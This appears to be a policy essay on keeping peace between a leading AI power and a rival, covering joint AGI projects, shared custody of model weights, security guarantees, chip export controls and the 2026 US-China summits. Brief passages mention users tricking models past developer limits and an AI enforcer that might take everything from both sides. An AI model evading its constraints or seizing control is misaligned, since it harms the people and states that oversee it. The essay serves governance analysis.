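Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, dropped the assumption that the vote is permanent and let the elite stage a coup. Britain never reversed its reforms, but Argentina, which introduced votes for all men in 1912, lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In the model, the elite are more tempted to stage a coup when democracy costs them more. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but that promise is not always credible. Likewise, a leader in AI that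 had given up more control would have more to gain from seizing it back.

Reforms that are hard to undo, such as land redistribution, make later coups less likely. But an elite that sees such a reform coming may stage a coup to prevent it, as Acemoglu and Robinson suggest happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. A leader in AI could likewise try to stop a transfer of control in the months before it took effect.

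### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a jointly run AI project in unusual detail. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

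The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10 per cent. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a deployment.

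These rules protect America's allies much better than they protect China. MacAskill wants to encourage China to join, but not as a founder. Even if China bought all 23 per cent, the United States and the other founders would hold 67 per cent, just enough to outvote it on a major decision. If China stayed outside and stopped training advanced models, it would receive some shares, access to the project's AI and a commitment that nobody would use that AI to violate its sovereignty. China would then have to trust a project mostly controlled by the United States to keep that commitment.

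The draft treaty attached to the proposal also leaves a gap in the allies' protection, because it omits the rule about the founders' agreement. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could take even major decisions alone.

The draft has no withdrawal clause. Its terms are interim, and the members must replace them within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat also began with interim terms, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent, though the most important decisions also needed some allied support. The permanent agreements, which took effect in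 1973, capped the US share at 40 per cent.

The United States therefore gave up control as agreed. But everyone involved had expected its technological dominance to decline, so it was trading influence it expected to lose anyway for control in the early years. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing. In that case, five years after AGI would be a very bad time for anyone else to renegotiate.

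### Seizing the project or leaving with its knowledge

Voting rules are of little use if one member can seize the computers. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country a kill switch. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require the agreement of six founders.

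Shamir's Secret Sharing splits a secret this way. The secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, two points are enough to find the crossing, but one point reveals nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require six points, so any six of the nine founders could recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

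This protects the weights in storage. But running the model requires loading usable weights onto chips, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. To prevent this, the members would need tamper-resistant chips like those proposed for capability limits.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests in a footnote that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States then took over the project, it might still have half the chips. At the current growth rate of the world's computing capacity, it would need about nine months to replace the rest, or longer if the Netherlands and Japan stopped supplying chip-making equipment.

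Such checks need not be perfect. In the earlier example where the leader could win for certain while destroying only a twentieth of the pie, the rival expects 2.40 from fighting now. If the kill switches gave any takeover a one-in-nine chance of failing and leaving the leader with nothing, the leader's expected value from fighting would fall from 9.50 to 8.44. The best offer it could credibly make would then rise from 1.45 to 2.40, just enough to keep the peace.

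Knowledge is harder to protect than chips or weights. International law generally bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal. But if a state left anyway, no court could make its scientists forget what they had learned. Baruch's plan had a similar weakness, since a country that seized an international atomic plant could have built a bomb sooner than one starting from scratch. A rival might find this weakness reassuring, because it would be less far behind if the project collapsed, but the leader would hesitate to let the rival in for the same reason.

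MacAskill has more doubts about the whole idea than he used to. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvements to its own software will be relatively modest, and that companies will, for ordinary commercial reasons, work out how to make AI do what its makers intend.

### Outside guarantors

Members of a joint project have to pool what they would otherwise use to protect themselves. Enemies ending a civil war have to do the same when they merge their armies. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. All six wars in which an outside state guaranteed both sides' safety ended in a successful settlement, compared with only two of the other 35.

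Most of those 35 wars never reached formal talks, so it is fairer to compare only the 17 wars that did. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. The two that settled without a guarantee, Colombia and Yemen, support her explanation, because neither side had its own organised army to launch a surprise attack.

The evidence is weaker than a perfect record suggests. Outside states may offer guarantees mainly in wars that are already close to ending. Walter also counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee only if they brought peace, so success in the two cases with the strongest guarantees is partly a matter of definition. Guarantors can also lose power. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed the 1972 settlement in Sudan but was out of power two years later. The war resumed in 1983, after Sudan's government had dismantled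 the south's self-rule.

Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs an interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing troops. She also found that settlements with weak guarantees had detailed power-sharing terms, while those with strong guarantees had vague political arrangements. The Sudanese settlement divided the southern army command equally between the two sides, and its only guarantee was the emperor's word. Lebanon's 1958 settlement did little more than create a four-man cabinet, but 14,000 American troops were there to enforce it. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter concluded that the parties need both security guarantees and a share of power.

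Some of the parties cared more about controlling armed force than about votes. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the movements fighting white rule in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army while his opponents held every seat in parliament than the other way round. A rival offered a board seat on an AI project would likewise have reason to ask who guards the data centres.

### Ukraine's assurances

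In December 1994, Ukraine agreed to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on its territory. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, reaffirming their commitments to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it (United Nations, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, 1994). Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

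The memorandum met none of Walter's conditions. It did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine or station troops there. The signatories promised to seek help from the Security Council only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto that help. In any other dispute, they had to consult each other. The English title uses the word "assurances", while the equally authoritative Russian and Ukrainian versions use words that mean "guarantees".

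Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine might not have been able to keep a usable arsenal, and it is hard to tell how much protection it gave up. But Ukraine could not get the weapons back, while Russia could break its promise at any time. A rival that dismantled its AI programme in return for a similar written promise would be in the same position, especially if the state leading in AI was one of the guarantors.

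Another problem with a bargain between the United States and China is that no other state has enough force to punish either of them. The most plausible guarantors are the countries that supply the chip industry. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States or sell it to China instead. That might slow a leader that broke its word, but the leader could still use the chips it already had. Most of these countries also depend on American protection, so China would doubt that they would punish the United States. They could still help by making a violation more harmful to the violator or more likely to fail, which was enough in the example above.

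### AI that refuses to help conquer

Technical constraints on AI might hold a leading country to its commitments when no outside guarantor can. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the leader to threaten other countries' survival later. One version is AI that lacks the abilities needed for conquest, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Another is AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them for conquest, even when its own government asks.

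Both are hard to build. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users already trick models into doing things the developers forbid, and a government could describe an offensive project as a defensive one or split it into harmless-looking tasks. It could also use AI for ordinary research and have people turn the results into weapons. To prevent that, the constraint would have to cover much of science, including work that could cure diseases.

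The rival would have to verify that every system it knew about had the constraint and that no unconstrained system existed elsewhere. Hidden data centres and secret methods would make this difficult, as they do for checks on capability limits.

If AI helps to build its successors, the constraint has to survive each new generation. Developers could try to make every system refuse to work on a successor that lacks the constraint, but people could still build one without the old system's help. Even if each generation had a 98 per cent chance of passing the constraint on, it would survive twenty generations only 67 per cent of the time.

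### Weapons that work only in defence

In the 1980s, Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. An active shield might fire only after detecting that an enemy had struck first. States already put locks on nuclear weapons, but these restrain individuals, not the government that owns the weapons.

A rival would want to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the leader was not building replacements without them. It would also look at the leader's other weapons, because even a perfect missile defence, which cannot be used to invade anyone, could make an invasion with ordinary weapons safer for the leader by removing the threat of retaliation.

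An active shield also has to detect correctly whether an attack has happened. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each government would have reason to argue for a test it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to agree on, because a missile that disables itself over foreign territory only has to detect its own location. The limit could still fail if somebody fed the missile a false position, and it would not protect against a cyberattack.

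### Automatic penalties and the Iranian snapback

A leader could also set up a kind of automated escrow, in which it would lose something valuable if it attacked. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike.

They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran deal, which restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted within 30 days of a reported violation to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). A veto can normally block sanctions, but here it could only block the vote to keep them lifted.

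Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour and nine against, according to the UN meeting record. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. According to the Europeans, the sanctions returned on 28 September.

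The procedure worked as its designers intended, but other states still had to carry out the penalty. According to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), Russia and China joined Iran in a letter to the United Nations rejecting the legality of the snapback. The analyst Darya Dolzikova, quoted in The Common Sense's *UN Sanctions Return on Iran as Legitimacy of Global Order Questioned*, expected the new measures to have "limited material impact" because most of the economic pressure on Iran came from American sanctions.

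The snapback also depended on three governments, which decided when to start it and had offered to delay it if Iran returned to talks, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. This discretion gave them something to bargain with. A penalty for a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could not depend on other governments to trigger it, because the leader could intimidate them.

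A machine would remove that weakness but could make a disastrous mistake. A detector with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. An enemy could also forge evidence of an attack to shut down the leader's defences. People could be allowed to override the machine to prevent such accidents, but a leader that had really attacked would use the override too. The leader could also build new data centres that were not connected to the switch.

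### AI as the missing enforcer

Two rivals might eventually use AI to build the enforcer that states lack. In principle, they could jointly train an AI system, inspect it, hold its weights in shared custody and give it control of enough weapons to punish whichever side broke the agreement. Unlike a human guarantor, the system would not age or lose an election.

The enforcer would not have to be completely reliable. In the running example, an equal split of every pie is worth 5.00 to the declining side, and fighting now is worth 4.00. If the enforcer failed to act after the first period, the declining side would get half of today's pie plus whatever it could still defend later, for a total of 3.02. It should therefore accept the arrangement if the enforcer has at least an even chance of working. But if failure meant that the AI took everything from both sides after the first period, each side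 would need to be about 78 per cent confident that the enforcer would work.

The hard part is getting an enforcer that both sides trust before the balance of power shifts. The leader knows more about building AI, so it could hide a flaw the rival could not find. Letting each side check the joint system with its own AI would help only if the rival's AI was good enough to find such flaws. Systems capable of this work may also arrive just as one side is pulling ahead, when that side least needs an agreement. The idea is therefore most promising if the two sides remain close and progress is gradual, but ordinary agreements are also easier to keep in those conditions.

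### Locking in the wrong rules

An irrevocable guarantee can't be corrected if it turns out to be flawed. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making AI respect state sovereignty through every future generation could just as easily preserve badly chosen or malicious rules. It would also conflict with a basic safety measure, since developers want to be able to change an AI system's goals when they discover a mistake.

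Even rules that both governments wanted could be bad for everyone else. The American and Chinese leaders might agree to protect each other's hold on power and divide the gains from AI between them. Respect for sovereignty could also prevent outsiders from helping people whose government was persecuting them. If an AI enforced such a bargain, it would be much harder to overturn than any treaty.

The usual safeguard is an expiry date or a way to amend the rules, but a rising side can use either to demand better terms once it is stronger. Requiring both sides' consent to any change would prevent that, but would also let whichever side benefited from a mistake keep it in place. A compromise would make a few narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on disarming first strikes, very hard to change and leave the division of wealth and technology open to renegotiation. The declining side could then lose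 income in later negotiations, but its survival would not depend on them.

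## Chip export controls and the rival's willingness to bargain

Capability limits, payments and shared control all need the rival's consent, but a leader can impose export controls alone. The United States has used them since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. They could help a lead-based regime by giving the leader more time and something to offer in negotiations. But they could also persuade the rival that the leader means to keep it behind permanently.

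### What the United States restricts

In November 2026, the best AI chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which required a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia sells better chips elsewhere. The United States also blocks exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China.

Chinese companies could partly avoid these limits by renting chips in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls issued a rule to restrict this (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total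 processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take roughly a century to perform 10^27 operations, the highest training ceiling in the proposed treaties. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them.

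The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers send chips to China through those countries. It abolishes the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. This leaves a gap in the controls, because a copy of the best American model might help a rival more than a shipment of chips would, though companies have their own reasons to guard their weights.

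Washington has tightened the controls over time, with several reversals, and Beijing has answered with controls of its own.

| When | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks the most advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed for China | |
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and more equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
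| April to August 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then allows them for a share of the revenue | Requires licences for several rare earths and discourages purchases of the H20 |
| November 2025 | Suspends a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries | Suspends the gallium ban for a year, and some rare-earth controls |
| January 2026 | Starts to review H200 licences case by case | |
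| August 2026 | | Admits some H200s case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access | Suspends the gallium ban for two more months |

### How China has answered

The H200 licences followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. Beijing then set its own limits on the purchases. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China.

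By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November, days after Huang left, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could still buy them with licences, so Washington had not formally withdrawn its offer.

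China's strongest countermeasure is its control of minerals that other countries' factories need. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the export licences it imposed on rare earths in April 2025 threatened production in the United States and Europe. A separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip and weapons makers use, is suspended until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026), 17 days after the US-China trade truce expires. Beijing has kept its ban on exports to American military users throughout.

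### How much computing power China has lost

The United States has received about seven times as much recent AI computing capacity as China. Export controls explain some of that gap, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, and nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

Estimates of China's AI chip output come mostly from people with a stake in the debate over export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would equal 4 per cent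 of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. In November 2026, Bessent still thought China's chips were "probably many years behind".

The chips waiting in Hong Kong therefore equal a year of Huawei's planned production in number, and each is faster than Huawei's. For this class of chip, Beijing's purchasing rules limited Chinese computing more than Washington's licences did. Washington's controls still matter for better chips and for the equipment Chinese factories would need to make them.

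Smuggling offsets some of the loss. A 2025 CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. That range is wide enough for either government to believe the estimate that suits it. The trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips had gone through Malaysia fit the range, since $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

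### The price of a deal

Suppose two countries divide a pie of size 1 every year, with a discount factor of 0.9. Without a regime, their rivalry takes 0.05 a year from each. That leaves the leader with 0.65 and the rival with 0.25 until the rival catches up, and each with 0.45 from then on. A regime would end the rivalry and fix the rival's share permanently. The table shows which shares both countries would prefer to no deal.

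| When the rival would catch up | Least the rival would accept | Most the leader would give |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| In 7 years | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Export controls that delay the rival make holding out less attractive, so the rival will settle for less. But the leader also becomes less willing to concede, and the range of acceptable deals stays as wide as before. A rival that expects to catch up in three years refuses an offer of 0.36, while one that needs seven years accepts it. The leader withdraws that offer if the rival would never catch up. Controls can therefore widen the gap too far for a deal, much as a widening gap ended the technology trade in Stafford and Trager's model.

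Controls can also make the leader's bargaining power run out sooner. If they push China into building a chip industry that it would otherwise have neglected, and it catches up in five years instead of seven, it will refuse 0.36 and want at least 0.37. Matching America's computing capacity this way would take China more than four years, even if China's capacity doubled every six months and America's every nine.

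All these figures assume that the rival's share is permanent. If the rival expects the leader to cut the share from 0.36 to 0.25 after two years, when it has no chip industry to fall back on, signing is worth 2.71 to it, compared with 3.46 from spending seven years catching up. A rival that thinks the controls are meant to keep it permanently inferior will expect such a cut, and longer controls will not make it sign.

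### Controls and early action

Controls can make an attack more or less likely, depending on which side is rising. In the running example, a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning a war today attacks if the rival's chance is about to reach 0.7. If controls keep the rival's chance at 0.6, the rival's best credible offer is worth 5.68 to the leader, just above the 5.60 it expects from fighting, so peace can hold without a treaty to limit the rival's capabilities.

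If the leader is the rising side, chip export controls can lead the rival to attack instead of bargaining. Suppose the two sides are equally strong now but expect the leader's chance of winning to reach 0.8. The leader can still offer the rival enough to keep the peace. If controls raise that future chance to 0.9, the leader's best offer is too small and the rival attacks. Washington should worry more about this case than about a shrinking lead, because the American lead looks somewhat more likely to grow than shrink over the next year or two. A rival with a large nuclear arsenal has much stronger reasons to wait than the one in this example, but the controls still give it more reason to attack.

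### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan's 1941 attack on the United States is the best-known case of a country attacking after a rival cut off something it needed. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which stopped the oil. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944 because of American shipbuilding. The longer Japan waited, the less oil it would have and the weaker it would be relative to the United States. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December and soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

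Roosevelt may not have wanted a complete embargo. He seems to have expected officials to license some sales, but a committee that included Dean Acheson of the State Department would not release the money to pay for them. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt knew and when. The United States nearly eased the embargo in November, when Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and American officials drafted a three-month truce with limited sales. They dropped the draft after China objected, and instead asked Japan to withdraw from China as well. Japan had been fighting there for four years and would not agree, so the embargo only partly explains the war.

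Chips differ from oil in ways that make the present controls less dangerous than the oil embargo on Japan. The embargo gave Japan a date by which its fleet would run out of fuel, but China keeps the chips it has and makes more, so the controls only slow the growth of its computing capacity. Japan could also seize oil by force, while China probably could not secure a supply of chips by seizing Taiwan, because the factories there depend on foreign equipment, materials and engineers. China could still destroy the factories or cut them off, which would badly hurt the American companies that buy most of the advanced chips. China would lose less from this if the controls had already ended its own access to those factories.

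The role of officials in 1941 has a closer parallel in the chip controls. BIS wrote that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the November rule. An expert quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) cites the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration. Bessent says that everyone is following Trump's instructions. Whoever is right, a rival that thinks officials can bypass a friendly president to tighten controls will put little trust in his word.

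### Relief from controls as a payment

Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, but the value of that offer depends on whether Beijing expects the relief to last. Suppose chip licences would be worth 0.05 a year to Beijing. They would be worth 0.50 in total if they were permanent, but only 0.09 if there were an even chance each year that Washington would cancel them for good. Beijing has seen Washington stop H20 sales and allow them again within a few months, and H200 shipments ended about ten months after licensing began. China would therefore be taking a large risk if it closed its own chip factories in exchange for such licences.

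Beijing has a good reason to limit imports of American chips. In Spaniel's model of nuclear bargaining, a state that halts its nuclear programme keeps receiving payments only while it can resume the programme. Chinese chip factories give Beijing similar leverage, but they need customers. By limiting imports, Beijing gives up computing power now to preserve its ability to manage without the United States later. It may also want to support Chinese companies, and the import limits alone cannot show which motive matters more.

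Delivered chips are a more credible concession because Washington cannot easily take them back. Beijing has still had doubts, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden controls in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Delivered chips also lose importance quickly as total capacity grows, just as chips in escrow would.

Chip-making equipment would be worth more to the rival than chips, and for longer, although it needs foreign parts and servicing. Supplying it would also end the leverage that the controls provide, so the leader has the most reason to withhold it.

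The leader faces the reverse difficulty, because a rival can break its promise after receiving the chips and keep them. Delivering chips in small batches, as long as the rival keeps complying, would limit the loss on both sides, as the early stages of the North Korean agreement did. This would work better than the present licences if each delivery depended on an agreed AI safeguard. The H200 licences carried security conditions and a tariff, but the reported terms did not require China to slow or limit its AI development.

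If the leader is rising, compensating the rival with chips rather than money has the advantage of also reducing the coming shift in power. But the leader would have to give up some of the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

### Amodei, Huang and Beijing

Amodei argued for export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might have it alone for a while, and might make their lead last by using it to help build better AI.

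His more recent plan to slow development gives the controls another purpose. A leader that is seven months ahead can stop for about seven months before its rival catches up, and each month that controls add to the lead allows another month of safety work. This is a strong argument for controls if the leader does slow down. But the rival cannot tell in advance whether the leader will use the extra time for safety or for the durable advantage that Amodei described in 2025, and Chinese critics have assumed the latter.

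Huang argued the opposite, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market in an April 2026 interview quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had a commercial interest, since it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. There is also a bargaining argument for selling, because a country that relies on American chips has something to lose if it breaks an agreement. Beijing's import limits weaken this argument. China will not let itself depend heavily on a supplier that has already cut it off, at least not for a chip of the H200's quality.

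Chinese officials describe the controls as a breach of faith. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the rule a departure from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. These statements are partly bargaining tactics, and American officials could reply that they never promised to leave the remote-access loophole open. Still, if the two governments disagree about what a summit settled, a larger agreement would need much more exact terms.

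CNAS recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI while opening diplomatic channels on AI. It expects the tension between rivalry and coordination to be permanent. The summits of autumn 2026 were close to a trial of this approach.

### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which both governments would call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The two sides also extended their trade truce by two months and were still working to restore rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank,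 saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

Washington did not want much more than this. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's remark is what one would expect from a leading state that values its lead more than a deal. Kratsios objects to international control on principle, so a smaller lead might not change his view.

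Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met there. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved in the decision. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so the new pledge covers more. Both governments may be willing to keep it because neither wants software to start a war. The pledge does not limit how powerful either side's AI becomes, and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account mentions no means of verification and no results from the exchange on testing.

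Chips do not seem to have been part of any offer. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on them, and that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". Washington therefore treated AI safety and chips as separate subjects, which protects the safety talks from the trade dispute but also means that it gets no restraint in return for easing chip controls.

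Beijing's response to the rule was mild. A week after threatening countermeasures, it extended the suspension of its gallium ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility." The earlier suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months, so Beijing can still retaliate soon if the next talks fail. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

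These events suggest that new controls would not quickly end the talks, but they offer little evidence that controls make China accept limits on AI. The clearest trade so far came in the 2025 truce, when each side suspended some of its export controls and China also promised soybean purchases and action on fentanyl. Beijing used its own mineral controls as leverage to get relief from American pressure. A few months of summits cannot show how either government would behave if it thought a decisive advantage was near.

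On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The first two overlap with current US-China talks. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Britain cannot offer China the chips whose export the United States controls.
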